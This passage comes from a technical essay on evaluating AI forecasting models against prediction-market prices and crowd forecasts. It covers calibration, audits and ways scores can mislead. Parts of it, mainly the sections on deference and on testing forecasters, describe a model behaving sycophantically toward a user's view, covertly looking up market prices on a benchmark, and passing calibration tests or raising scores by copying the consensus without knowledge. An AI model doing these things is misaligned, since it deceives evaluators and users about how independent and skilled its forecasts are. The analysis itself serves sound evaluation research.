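All these comparisons treat a price of 60 cents as a forecast of 60%. Manski challenged that reading in 2006. Suppose 100 traders each have a dollar, ignore risk and stake it all on the treaty. Sixty of them think it has a 65% chance and forty think it has a 10% chance, so their mean belief is 43%. At a price of 60 cents, the optimists' $60 buys 100 Yes contracts, and the pessimists' $40 buys 100 No contracts at 40 cents each. The two sides match, so the market clears at a price 17 points above the mean belief.

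In Manski's model, the share of traders who think the event's probability is above the price q is equal to q. The mean belief is lowest if these traders' beliefs are just above q and everyone else's are zero, which gives q². It is highest if these traders are certain of the event and everyone else's beliefs are just below q, which gives 2q − q². A price of 60 cents is therefore compatible with any mean belief from 36% to 84%.

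If the same hundred traders have the logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume, the price settles instead at their mean belief, 43 cents. The sixty optimists' beliefs are then 22 points above the price and the forty pessimists' are 33 points below it, and purchases and sales balance because 60 × 22 = 40 × 33. The price therefore equals the traders' average belief in this model but not in Manski's, though a Lowy Institute commentary treats it as a mathematical fact that the two differ.

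The dispute matters less than it might seem for scoring forecasts, because a price should match the share of events that happen, not the traders' mean belief. If the optimists are right about the treaty, the price of 60 cents is a better forecast than the mean of 43%.

### Where the errors come from

The best-known error in betting prices is the favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely events cost too much and likely events too little. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) examined 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices were persistently too close to 50% (underconfidence). On Kalshi, time remaining, subject, the interaction between them, and trade size together explained 87.3% of the variation in calibration, though this figure measures how regular the errors are rather than their size.

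One cause could be that people overestimate small chances. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?*, a blog analysis of Metaculus, found that the site's crowd gave very unlikely events too high a probability and nearly certain events too low a one, although nobody there was betting. Another possible cause is the way trades happen. SportsGameOdds' *Prediction Markets Beat Professional Forecasters*, a vendor's summary of the research, describes a University College Dublin study of Kalshi that compared traders who post offers with those who accept them. Both groups overpaid for long shots, but the bias was larger for those who accepted offers.

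Money tied up in long contracts pushes prices in the same direction. Suppose cash earns 4% a year and a contract on an impossible event has a year to run. If Yes trades at 3 cents, a trader who buys No locks up 97 cents for a year to earn 3 cents, which is less than the interest on cash. Traders therefore have a reason to correct the price only when it is above about 3.8 cents. Likewise, a certain event can trade as low as about 96.2 cents. An exchange can shrink this error by paying interest on open positions.

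Interest explains little when a contract is close to ending. Globes found traders paying 4 cents for a contract on whether the United States would confirm the existence of aliens by the end of the year. With about two months left, interest at 4% would account for less than one cent of that price.

Fees have a similar effect at every price. If each purchase carries a 2-cent fee, a trader who knows that the treaty has a 70% chance expects to profit from buying Yes only if its price is below 68 cents, and from buying No only if the price of Yes is above 72 cents. The price of Yes can therefore settle anywhere between 68 and 72 cents.

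Larger errors go uncorrected in thinly traded markets because few people are watching and a small order can move the price. The Council on Foreign Relations says most geopolitical markets, except those on elections, are thinly traded. It also says American law bars US-licensed exchanges from offering contracts on war, terrorism and assassination.

Decker, however, found that markets with a larger total volume were not generally more accurate. People may bet more on events that are harder to predict, which could distort that comparison, so he also looked at traders who had just won bets on Polymarket. They tended to put their winnings into the kinds of market they already used, which gave those markets extra money for reasons unrelated to how hard the questions were. The extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run. Decker points out that people might still invest in better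 forecasts if they expect a market to be large.

The amount of money in a market also affects how easily someone can manipulate its price. Before Israel's 2026 election, about $49 million had been traded on Polymarket's contracts on the next prime minister, but Gilead told Globes that a few thousand dollars could still influence the prices. That figure is his judgement rather than a measurement. He expected political actors to try this in the final days before the vote, when pollsters are not allowed to publish. Manipulation distorts a provisional score most if it happens on the day the evaluator records q1, because other traders may not have had time to push the price back.

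Insiders make a market price more accurate, but often too late to help a forecaster. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* describes a surge in bets on María Corina Machado hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize. A forecast from the day before that gave her the right probability based on public information would have looked too low against the later price.

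Ambiguous rules cause a different kind of error, because traders forecast how the exchange will resolve the question. Suppose the treaty has a 70% chance of entering fully into force by December and a further 10% chance of applying only provisionally. If traders think there is an even chance that the exchange would count provisional application as a yes, the correct price is 75 cents. A model's forecast of 0.70, based on a strict reading of the question, will seem five points too low even though it is the correct probability that the treaty enters fully into force.

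### How error falls as resolution approaches

Augenblick and Rabin's identity for revisions also applies to prices. If prices are calibrated and the earlier price adds no information to the later one, the later price's average squared error is lower by exactly the average squared move between them. At 60 cents, the treaty contract has an expected squared error of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. If the price typically moves by three points in a week, waiting a week reduces that error by only 0.03² = 0.0009, or about 0.4%.

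The table below shows how the expected error would fall in two invented cases. In the first, news arrives at a steady rate until December. In the second, no news arrives until a parliamentary vote in late November settles the question.

| Date | Weeks left | Steady news | One decisive vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 43 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 9 March | 42 | 0.234 | 0.240 |
| 1 June | 30 | 0.168 | 0.240 |
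| 30 November | 4 | 0.024 | 0 |

Even with steady news, the price on 9 March is barely more accurate than the price a week earlier. An evaluator who uses the later price therefore scores forecasts against almost the same crowd opinion, with a week of noise added.

Prices in real markets often reflect much of the available information early. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, which studies markets on the results of social science experiments, cites findings that prices absorb most information soon after opening and then fluctuate around a stable level. To reduce the effect of these fluctuations, the researchers also ran their tests on prices averaged over the second half of the trading period. In Crosier's temperature markets, the price led the public forecast after an hour, and between updates the public forecast moved four times as far toward the market as the market moved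 toward it.

Prices become more accurate over longer periods, and Gilead confirms that events further ahead were harder to predict. But measuring the improvement requires following the same contracts over time. Contracts that exist 90 days before resolution are usually about different things from contracts that opened yesterday, so comparing the two groups mixes the effect of time with differences in question difficulty.

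Even when prices become more accurate on average, many individual moves can be in the wrong direction. According to CNA's *The odds racket in prediction markets*, a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader by 31 March 2026 peaked at 44.5% on 14 January. It stood at 27% on 28 February, hours before his death. The later price had a squared error of 0.53, compared with 0.31 for the earlier one. The fall doesn't prove that traders were irrational, because the chance of an event before a fixed deadline should normally shrink as the days pass without it.

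### Why the average does not cover a benchmark's questions

A platform can be perfectly calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated on the questions a benchmark uses. Suppose it has 1,000 contracts priced at 75 cents. 800 concern sport and economics, and 78% of those events happen. The other 200 concern security, and 63% of those happen, the rate given in the Globes interview. In total, 624 + 126 = 750 events happen, which matches the 75% implied by the prices. But a benchmark built only from the security questions would use reference probabilities that are 12 points too high.

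Benchmarks can also select questions by criteria other than subject. A benchmark might leave out contracts priced near 0 or 1, prefer questions in the news, or keep only those that run for months, and each rule changes the mix of errors. Selection matters even within one subject. Suppose traders price every treaty at 0.70 because they cannot tell the 90% cases from the 50% ones. A benchmark that picks only treaties with a government majority behind them may end up with mostly 90% cases, for which the price is 20 points too low.

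Checking the questions that have already resolved can hide the problem. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean toward the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses in the benchmark. But Le found that calibration varies with time remaining, so good results on one-week questions are weak evidence about the accuracy of prices a year before resolution.

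To measure the error in market prices, an evaluator needs resolved questions chosen by the same rule as the unresolved ones. If their outcomes are independent, about 65 resolved contracts priced at 75 cents are enough to detect a 12-point error at two standard errors. Detecting a two-point error takes nearly 1,900 contracts, and an error that small can still reverse the ranking of two similar models.

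### AI systems among the traders

Language models may increasingly influence the crowd forecasts and market prices used to score them. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives the best AI forecasting system 30 points on a rough scale, the wisdom of crowds 25 and professional superforecasters 35, and describes these numbers as approximate and partly guessed. If they are even roughly right, many traders and forecasters would do better by consulting a model.

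Including AI forecasts in a crowd forecast could make it a more accurate but less fair reference. Suppose human and AI forecasts both typically miss the true probability by ten percentage points, in unrelated directions, and the crowd forecast is a weighted average of the two. An evaluator then scores two equally accurate models, one that makes the same errors as the AI systems in the crowd and one that makes independent errors.

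| AI share of the crowd forecast | Crowd's squared error | Distance of the model with shared errors | Distance of the independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 20% | 0.0068 | 0.0128 | 0.0168 |
| 50% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0150 |
| 80% | 0.0068 | 0.0008 | 0.0168 |

When AI systems supply half of the crowd forecast, its squared error is half what it was with humans alone. But scored against this forecast, the model that shares the AI systems' errors seems three times as good as its equally accurate rival, and 21 times as good when AI systems supply 80% of the forecast.

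AI systems' errors might affect a market price even if the systems influence only a small share of trades. *Polymarket is Making Wars More Dangerous*, a newsletter, cites a study of every transaction on Polymarket that attributes informed trading to about 3% of traders. If a few of those traders relied on the same model, its errors could reach the price even if most people traded on their own opinions.

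There is little evidence that this has happened. Li, Li and Cong's correlation of 0.62 between different models' squared errors is suggestive, but a surprising outcome increases everyone's error, so human forecasters' errors would be correlated too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives some evidence against it. This AI system was less accurate than the consensus on heavily traded markets, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the consensus alone. Prices at that time therefore did not reflect everything the system could contribute, and its errors were at least partly different from the traders'.

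Vaticinus Research later found that frontier models add almost nothing to the price. This may be because traders already use such models, because the models find the price or news based on it, or because the models have no information that traders lack.

Trading records cannot easily separate these explanations. Globes notes that Polymarket's international users can trade under a pseudonym. Kalshi verifies identities, but a verified person may still be following a model's advice. Older calibration results don't show which explanation is right either, because the markets have changed so much. Fortune cites an estimate that annualised trading volume grew from $300 million to between $40 billion and $50 billion within months in 2025. A forecasting site can exclude known automated accounts from its crowd forecast, but to get a reference free of AI errors, it would also have to stop its human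 forecasters from consulting a model.

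## When agreement with a later price shows calibration

Suppose a model made 1,000 forecasts in March, and by June every question has a current price but few have resolved. The evaluator cannot yet draw a reliability diagram, which shows how often events happened at each forecast probability, but can draw a provisional one that uses the average June price in place of that frequency. If the questions that the model gave 0.70 now trade at 0.66 on average, the provisional diagram shows the model's forecasts in that group as four percentage points too high.

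Apart from sampling error, the provisional diagram matches the true one if the later price is a sufficient reference for the model:

E[Y | p, q1] = q1.

This means that among events with the same forecast and the same later price, the share that happen equals the price. To prove the result, hold the forecast p fixed and average both sides over the later prices that go with it. The left side becomes E[Y | p], because the frequencies in the subgroups, weighted by their sizes, average to the frequency in the whole group. The right side becomes E[q1 | p]. Therefore

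E[Y | p] = E[q1 | p].

Suppose the model gave 200 questions a probability of 0.70, and by June, 120 of them trade at 0.90 and 80 at 0.30. The average price is 0.66. If the price is sufficient, about 108 events in the first group and 24 in the second will happen, or 66% of the 200. The evaluator can work this out before any questions resolve.

### What the condition demands

For the price to be sufficient, it must be right on average, so that 90% of the events trading at 0.90 happen. It must also already reflect any information about the outcome that is in the model's forecast, so that among events trading at 0.90, those the model gave 0.70 happen as often as those it gave 0.95.

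In *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Strähl and Ziegel (2015) study the same condition for any group of forecasters. They call a forecaster cross-calibrated if its probabilities remain correct after we take the other forecasters' probabilities into account. A sufficient price is one that is cross-calibrated with respect to the model.

The condition applies to the price on 1 June, not the one on 2 March. A model's March forecast may have reflected information that traders learned only in April. The forecast would then have a positive gain over the March price, and the June price could still be sufficient. Waiting longer makes the second requirement easier to meet, provided that the information reaches traders before the evaluator records the price.

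A price can also be sufficient for one forecaster and not for another. Vaticinus Research found that forecasts from frontier language models added almost no information to the market price, so the price is plausibly sufficient for those models. Superforecasters in the same analysis added a great deal, so the price at the time of their forecasts was not sufficient for them. The provisional diagram is therefore least reliable for forecasters who have the most information beyond what the price reflects.

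The proof requires only that the price's errors average zero among the events that received each forecast, which is a slightly weaker condition than sufficiency. For example, every treaty might have a 70% chance of entering into force, while careless trading leaves half the contracts at 0.60 and half at 0.80. These prices are miscalibrated, since 70% of the treaties enter into force at either price. A model that gives every treaty 0.70 still gets a correct provisional diagram, because the errors cancel.

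### When the model and the price share an error

If another model copied those careless prices, the errors would no longer cancel. The treaties it gave 0.60 would trade at 0.60, and those it gave 0.80 would trade at 0.80, so it would look perfectly calibrated even though its forecasts were ten points too low in one group and ten points too high in the other. An evaluator who compared only the average price with the overall frequency would find no error, because both are 70%.

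A model can make the same mistakes as traders without copying them, for example by drawing on the same news. In Gilead's account, security events priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time. Suppose a model also assigned 0.75 to 200 such events, and their later prices still averaged 0.75. The provisional diagram would show no error, but at the 63% rate only about 126 of the events would happen, so the model's forecasts would be about 12 points too high.

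### When the model knows more than the price

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to half of a set of questions and 0.1 to the other half. The events happen 90% of the time in the first group and 10% of the time in the second. Traders don't have the model's information, so every contract trades at 0.5 until it resolves.

The price is calibrated because half of all the events happen. The model is also calibrated and is far more useful than the price, but the provisional diagram shows its forecasts as 40 points too high at 0.9 and 40 points too low at 0.1. The scores are just as misleading. The table compares the model with a constant forecast of 0.5 and with a guesser who tosses a coin to choose between 0.9 and 0.1.

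| Forecaster | Squared distance from the price | Brier score once outcomes are known |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Informed model | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Random guesser | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Before the questions resolve, the evaluator cannot tell the informed model from the guesser. Both give 0.9 to half the questions and 0.1 to the rest, and every price is 0.5. Any rule applied to those numbers in June must therefore accept both forecasters or neither.

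In less extreme cases, some of the model's information reaches the price. Suppose the model and the price are both calibrated, and the model has all the information in the price and more. The slope of a line fitted to the provisional diagram is then the variance of the prices divided by the variance of the forecasts. This ratio is below 1, so the model looks overconfident even though it is calibrated. A model that looks overconfident against prices may therefore be overconfident, or it may have information that traders do not yet have.

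### Splitting the calibration gap

The difference between how often events happen and the probability the model gave them has two parts:

E[Y | p] − p = (E[q1 | p] − p) + E[Y − q1 | p].

The first part compares the average later price with the forecast, so the evaluator can compute it in June. The second part is the price's average error among events that received forecast p, and computing it requires outcomes.

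| Forecast | Part visible in June | Part that needs outcomes | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, error shared with traders | 0 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| 0.9, informed model | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 0.9, random guesser | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |

Without outcomes, an evaluator can certify calibration only by assuming a limit on the price's average error. If that error is at most 0.03 in either direction at this forecast, and the visible gap is −0.02, the true gap lies between −0.05 and +0.01. The evaluator could report that the model is calibrated to within 0.05, provided that the price is accurate to within 0.03 on average.

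The assumed bound on the price's error has to hold within each group of events that the model gave the same forecast, and good calibration of the platform as a whole does not ensure this. In the case of the informed model, the price's average error is zero over all questions, and also over all questions trading at 0.5, but it is 40 points at each of the model's two forecasts. A study of past prices cannot be used to check the bound unless it includes the model's forecasts.

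### What a calibrated price can rule out

An evaluator might assume that the price is calibrated without assuming that it reflects all the information in the model's forecasts. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out what follows from this weaker assumption in *Calibration without Ground Truth*. They call two forecasters mutually calibrated if some possible pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. Checking this requires only the forecasts.

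In one example, a forecaster gives half the cases 10% and the other half 70%, which implies that 40% of the events will happen. A reference forecaster gives every case 50%. They cannot both be calibrated, because the same events cannot happen both 40% and 50% of the time.

If the reference is the calibrated one, the smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction raises both forecasts by ten points, to 20% and 80%. This lowers the average Brier score by 0.01, regardless of how the events that happen are split between the two groups. But if the first forecaster was right and only 40% of the events happen, the same adjustment raises the average score by 0.01.

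Kong and colleagues prove that an improvement is guaranteed exactly when a forecaster is not mutually calibrated with a calibrated reference. The random guesser passes the test for mutual calibration because its forecasts average 0.5, as the price does, so some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. Failing the test therefore shows that a model is miscalibrated, if the price is calibrated, but passing does not show that the model is calibrated.

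The method worked well on multiple-choice questions. Kong and colleagues tested it on three language models with eight billion parameters each. They used the original version of each model as a reference for the version trained to follow instructions, which was usually more accurate but also overconfident. On one set of general-knowledge questions, calibration error fell from 0.127 to 0.035 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.253 to 0.134 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The original models were not perfectly calibrated either. The researchers show that the guaranteed improvement shrinks as the reference's calibration error grows, and they recommend the method only where prior knowledge or a small set of known answers supports the choice of reference.

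### Auditing the price on resolved questions

A small number of outcomes can also supply the missing part of the calibration gap. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general way to combine many easily obtained predictions with a few real measurements. The method averages the predictions over the large set, then subtracts their mean error on the small measured set. This makes the estimate right on average even if the predictions are biased.

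In a calibration audit, the later price is the cheap prediction and the outcome is the real measurement. Suppose the model gave 0.70 to 1,000 questions that are still open, and their later prices average 0.68. It also gave 0.70 to 100 similar questions that have resolved, and on those the outcomes averaged 0.04 below the later prices. The estimated frequency is

0.68 − 0.04 = 0.64,

so the estimated calibration gap is −0.06. The model's distance from the price accounts for two of these six points, and the price's own error accounts for the other four.

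The standard error of the estimate is

√(variance of (Y − q1) / 100 + variance of q1 / 1,000).

If q1(1 − q1) averages 0.09, the variance of Y − q1 is also about 0.09 and the variance of q1 is about 0.13. The standard error with the prices is then about 0.03. With the 100 outcomes alone, it would be about 0.047, because the outcomes have a variance of about 0.22. The six-point gap is therefore nearly two standard errors from zero with the prices and about 1.3 without them.

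An average of 0.09 means that most prices have moved a long way since March. For instance, 725 of the 1,000 questions might be trading at 0.90 and 275 at 0.10. If all of them were still at 0.68, the variance of Y − q1 would be about 0.22 and the prices would not improve the estimate. An audit that used prices from a week after the forecasts would gain very little, because most prices would not have moved far by then.

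Adding more open questions helps only up to a point. With a million of them, the standard error would still be 0.03, because the price's error has to be estimated from 100 outcomes. To detect a gap of five points at two standard errors, the evaluator would need about 180 resolved questions alongside the 1,000 open ones, compared with about 350 using outcomes alone. In this example, the prices roughly halve the number of outcomes the evaluator has to wait for.

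If the prices are poor, the correction can do harm. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, points out that the original method can give wider intervals than the outcomes alone, and develops a version that adapts to the quality of the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate of an average with an adjustable weight λ. In the notation used here, it is

λ × (average q1 on open questions) + average of (Y − λq1) on resolved questions.

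Setting the weight λ to 0 ignores the prices, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. If the prices are calibrated, a λ of about 0.9 gives the smallest standard error with the numbers above. If the prices are unrelated to the outcomes, the best λ is 0.

### Which resolved questions can serve

The audit assumes that the resolved and open questions come from the same population. Angelopoulos and colleagues have extensions that handle some kinds of difference between the two, but the evaluator has to know what the difference is. For example, the price's error on a hundred resolved questions about football would be a poor guide to its error on open questions about treaties.

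The audit must also use prices from the same stage as the evaluation. If the evaluator scores open questions 13 weeks after the forecast, the audit should use the price 13 weeks after the forecast on the resolved questions, because the last price before resolution would usually have a much smaller error. The standard error also assumes that the questions are independent.

The problem is harder for a new model, because the second part of the gap depends on the model's own forecasts. The model must therefore have forecast the 100 resolved questions itself, and a model released in March will have no record on ten-month questions until the following January. The evaluator could use an older model's record and assume that the new model's forecasts relate to the price in the same way, but that assumption is weakest if the new model is much better.

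An auditor could also ask the new model about past events, but if the answers have leaked into its training data, its forecasts will predict the price's errors far better than they would on open questions. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the model has information that traders lacked, and could dismiss real overconfidence on the open questions.

### Why questions that resolve early mislead

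The easiest outcomes to collect in June are those of questions that have already resolved, but using them can bias the audit badly. A question like "Will this happen by 31 December?" can resolve in May only if the answer is yes. A no usually can't be confirmed until the deadline.

Suppose a model correctly gives a probability of 0.70 to each of 1,000 questions of this kind. If the 700 events that happen are spread evenly over the ten months from March to December, 210 questions will have resolved yes by 1 June. Of the other 790, 490 (62%) will eventually resolve yes, so an accurate market on that date prices each of the 790 at 0.62.

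| What the evaluator does on 1 June | Estimated frequency | Apparent error of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the 210 resolved questions | 0.62 | 8 points too high |
| Uses the 210 to correct the price of the rest | 0.96 | 26 points too low |
| Keeps all 1,000 and counts the resolved ones as 1 | 0.70 | None |

The second row assumes that the evaluator uses the last price before each event happened. Those prices average about 0.66, so they look 34 points too low against 210 outcomes that were all yes. The correction raises 0.62 to 0.96. Both the model and the market are perfectly calibrated in this example, and the entire error comes from the choice of questions.

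Keeping all 1,000 questions fixes the provisional diagram. The evaluator should select questions for the audit sample by deadline instead of by whether they have resolved. For the treaty forecasts, a suitable sample would be every comparable question that had a ten-month window and has passed its deadline, whether it resolved in the first week or on the last day.

For tests on past events, Paleka and colleagues similarly recommend keeping a question only if the evaluator could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, in a set restricted to questions that had resolved by January 2024. A forecaster who knows how the researchers chose such questions can work out the answers without knowing anything about the subject.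 In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this reason.

Some questions have the opposite bias. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer was known by 2025, it had to be no. Mixing both kinds of question in one audit might make the average error look small, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel at each forecast probability.

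### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Even if the evaluator waits for every outcome and finds the model well calibrated, that can be weak evidence that the model has any information about the events. A forecaster who knows only the base rate can be calibrated by always forecasting it. *Asymptotic Calibration*, a 1998 paper by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, proves that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even the base rate.

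In *Asymptotic Calibration*, a forecaster predicts a long sequence of yes/no events, such as rain on successive days, and sees each outcome before making the next forecast. A randomised strategy can make the forecasts and the observed frequencies agree as closely as desired in the long run, whatever the outcomes are.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, explain the result as a game. The forecaster chooses from a list of probabilities such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and an opponent chooses the weather to make the forecasts look as miscalibrated as possible. If the forecaster knew how the opponent was randomising, each day's forecast could be the true chance of rain, rounded to the nearest number on the list. Over enough days, the calibration error would be about the size of the rounding. The minimax theorem, which applies to games where one player's loss is the other's gain, then implies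 that the forecaster can do just as well without this knowledge if both players can randomise. Some strategy must therefore keep the calibration error small against every possible sequence of weather.

The randomisation is essential because an opponent that could predict each forecast exactly could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise.

Stricter checks can catch some such forecasters, but not all. Foster and Vohra consider weather that repeats two dry days followed by two wet ones. A constant forecast of 50% matches the frequency of rain over all days, and also over odd days and even days taken separately. It fails on the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. But the survey reports a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a single randomised strategy can pass, in the long run, every check a computer program could carry out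 on past outcomes.

The economist Alvaro Sandroni extended the result beyond calibration to any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and, at least 95% of the time, passes someone who states the true probabilities. He proved that a forecaster with no knowledge of the process can also pass such a test at least 95% of the time, whatever happens. Keeping the test secret does not prevent this, because a random choice among such tests is itself a test of the same kind. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) concludes that a test open to this strategy has essentially no capacity to reject a strategic expert.

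These theorems apply less directly to forecasting the treaty than to forecasting the weather. The strategies depend on seeing outcomes between forecasts, and a model that answers all 1,000 questions on 2 March sees none. The theorems also show only that such strategies exist, which does not imply that language models have found one. Still, they show that a good calibration record is not enough to establish expertise, even in the ideal case where the evaluator has every outcome.

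Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2023) illustrates the problem with an example in which it rains every other day. Forecasts of 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days are calibrated, and so is a constant 50%, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Foster and Hart recommend testing expertise with the Brier score because it also reflects discrimination, and they show that a forecaster's miscalibration can be removed without losing discrimination. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) defines the aim as matching the original forecaster's score minus its calibration error.

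Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on coin flips, so no single Brier score is good for every set of questions. The score is much more informative when compared with another forecaster's score on the same questions.

### Testing forecasters against each other

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, show that comparing forecasters can defeat strategies for gaming a calibration test. They group events by the forecasts of everyone being tested, not just one person's. If one forecaster repeatedly gives a rise in unemployment a 40% chance when another gives it 30%, the frequency of rises on those occasions can't match both forecasts, so at least one forecaster must fail.

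A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass this test in the long run, whatever the others do. When such an expert is present, a forecaster who doesn't know them fails for all but a topologically small set of possible processes, though these exceptions need not be improbable. If nobody knows the true probabilities, a stricter version of the test still prevents two forecasters from both passing, except on a topologically small set of outcome sequences, but it also fails some experts.

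*Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gets a similar result with a simpler comparison. It multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened and favours the forecaster with the larger product. This ranks forecasters the same way as adding up their logarithmic scores. If the informed model from the earlier example is right on nine questions out of ten, its product is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. A price that stays at 0.5 gets about 0.001. The ten outcomes would favour the model by about 40 to 1, even though scoring against the price had made it look worse than a constant forecast. This comparison can show which of two forecasters is better informed, but it will still favour one of them if neither is informed.

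Testing every combination of forecasts takes far more data. Strähl and Ziegel simulated Feinberg and Stewart's test with two forecasters, each choosing among five ranges of probability, which gives 25 combinations. One forecaster knew the true probability of every event. With 10,000 events, the test classified this forecaster as cross-calibrated in only 11% of runs, because some combinations were so rare that chance still dominated the event frequencies within them. With a million events, the figure was 85%.

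For a model and a market price, a regression can test sufficiency with much less data. The evaluator predicts the outcome from the later price and then adds the model's forecast, as in the encompassing test but with q1 in place of q0. If adding the forecast improves predictions on questions not used to fit the regression, the later price was not sufficient. Finding no improvement is weaker evidence of sufficiency, especially with only a hundred outcomes.

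All these comparisons depend on the forecasters disagreeing. Feinberg and Stewart assume that forecasters cannot coordinate their random choices, because pretenders who could would act as a single forecaster and pass together. A model that always repeats the market price has the same advantage. The two never differ, so comparing them provides no evidence that either is right.

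## How deferring to the consensus raises the score

A model can benefit from the price without repeating it exactly. Suppose that on 2 March a second model gives the treaty a 0.40 chance based only on the news. When its input also includes the contract's current price of 0.60, it submits 0.56. Its squared distance from the June price of 0.75 falls from 0.1225 to 0.0361, although the only information added is what traders think.

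### Three routes to the same forecast

The evaluator sees only the 0.56, and the model could have reached it by treating the price as evidence. Traders have money at stake, and some may have followed the treaty for months. A forecaster who disagrees with them should usually move toward their price, by an amount that depends on how accurate such prices have been.

The model could also have looked up the live price without being asked to, and the evaluator may then believe the forecast is independent. Good Judgment suspects that some entrants on ForecastBench look up prices this way. A lookup can produce a small positive gain if the model finds a fresher price than the evaluator's q0.

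The last possibility is sycophancy, in which the model shifts its forecast toward a view because someone holds it, and by more than the view is worth as evidence. This improves a provisional score only if that person's view happens to be close to the later price. If the market is at 0.60, a user who mentions that price moves the forecast toward the reference, but one who insists on 0.95 moves the forecast past it.

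### What deference does to the score

Let s be the model's own estimate and w the weight it puts on the price, so that w = 1 is a pure copy. (In the earlier regressions, w was the weight on the model.) The submitted forecast is

p = (1 − w)s + w·q0,

and its distance from the later price is

p − q1 = (1 − w)(s − q0) − (q1 − q0).

Suppose the model's own error, measured here as its deviation from the earlier price, has standard deviation 0.25. The later price move has standard deviation 0.08, both average zero, and neither predicts the other. The expected squared distance is then

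(1 − w)² × 0.0625 + 0.0064.

The last column of the table assumes that prices are calibrated, that q0(1 − q0) averages 0.20, and that the model's deviations from the price carry no information about the outcome.

| Weight on the price | Squared distance from q1 | Gain over the price | Brier score once outcomes are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | −0.0625 | 0.263 |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | −0.0156 | 0.216 |
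| 0.8 | 0.009 | −0.0025 | 0.203 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.200 |

Putting 80% of the weight on the price removes 87% of the squared distance, even though the model's own estimate, s, is no more accurate. A much better forecaster who ignores the price, with an error standard deviation of 0.10, would have a squared distance of 0.016 and rank below the model that defers to the price. Scoring against outcomes later doesn't correct this, because deferring also improves the Brier score.

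Deferring to the price still accounts for most of the improvement when the model has a little real information. If the price later moves, on average, a tenth of the way toward the model's own estimate, with the other numbers unchanged, reporting that estimate gives a squared distance of 0.0564. Copying the current price gives 0.0064, and the best blend, with 90% of the weight on the price, gives 0.0058. Copying the price therefore reduces the squared distance by 0.05, and using the model's information reduces it by only another 0.0006.

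The gain over the price is more informative, because deference alone can raise it to zero but no higher. The regression slope is harder to interpret, because deference shrinks every disagreement without changing the price moves. If the slope for the model's own estimates is b, the slope for its submitted forecasts is b / (1 − w). With b = 0.1 and w = 0.8, the evaluator measures a slope of 0.5. A slope of zero stays at zero unless the model copies the price completely, which leaves no disagreements to measure.

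### When following the price is right

None of this makes deference a mistake. Suppose the price and the model's own estimate both miss the true probability by independent errors that average zero, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.25. The most accurate blend then gives the price a weight of

0.25² / (0.25² + 0.05²) = 0.96.

A model whose own estimate is 0.40 should therefore submit 0.592 when the price is 0.60. If the price already reflects all the information the model has, it should submit 0.60. Anyone deciding whether to insure a shipment against the treaty's failure would want 0.592 or 0.60 rather than 0.40.

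But a model whose own estimate was 0.80 should submit 0.608. The two models' own estimates for the treaty differ by 40 percentage points, while their submitted forecasts differ by only about 1.5. To recover a model's own estimate, an evaluator who knew the weight would have to multiply the gap between forecast and price by 26. Rounding the forecast to the nearest percentage point could then put that estimate off by as much as 13 points, even before any random variation in the model's answers.

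The hidden estimate matters because people also ask models about events that no market covers. For those events, the model that submitted 0.592 would have to rely on the judgment that produced its hidden estimate of 0.40.

### Showing models other people's forecasts

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 2 make forecasts, then showed them the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise. The revised forecasts were between 17% and 28% more accurate. Simply averaging the model's first forecast with the human median was even more accurate, so the models benefited from seeing the crowd's forecast but didn't weight it especially well.

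Yang and colleagues gave models market prices, news, both, or neither for 100 Prophet Arena events. Average Brier scores were best with both and worst with neither. Models with only prices did almost as well as those with both, although adding news made accuracy less variable. Models given prices generally forecast probabilities that were close to them but less extreme. Llama 4 Scout, for example, rarely gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, even when the market price was that extreme. If the prices were already too close to 50%, as Le found on Kalshi, these less extreme forecasts would be less accurate than the prices themselves.

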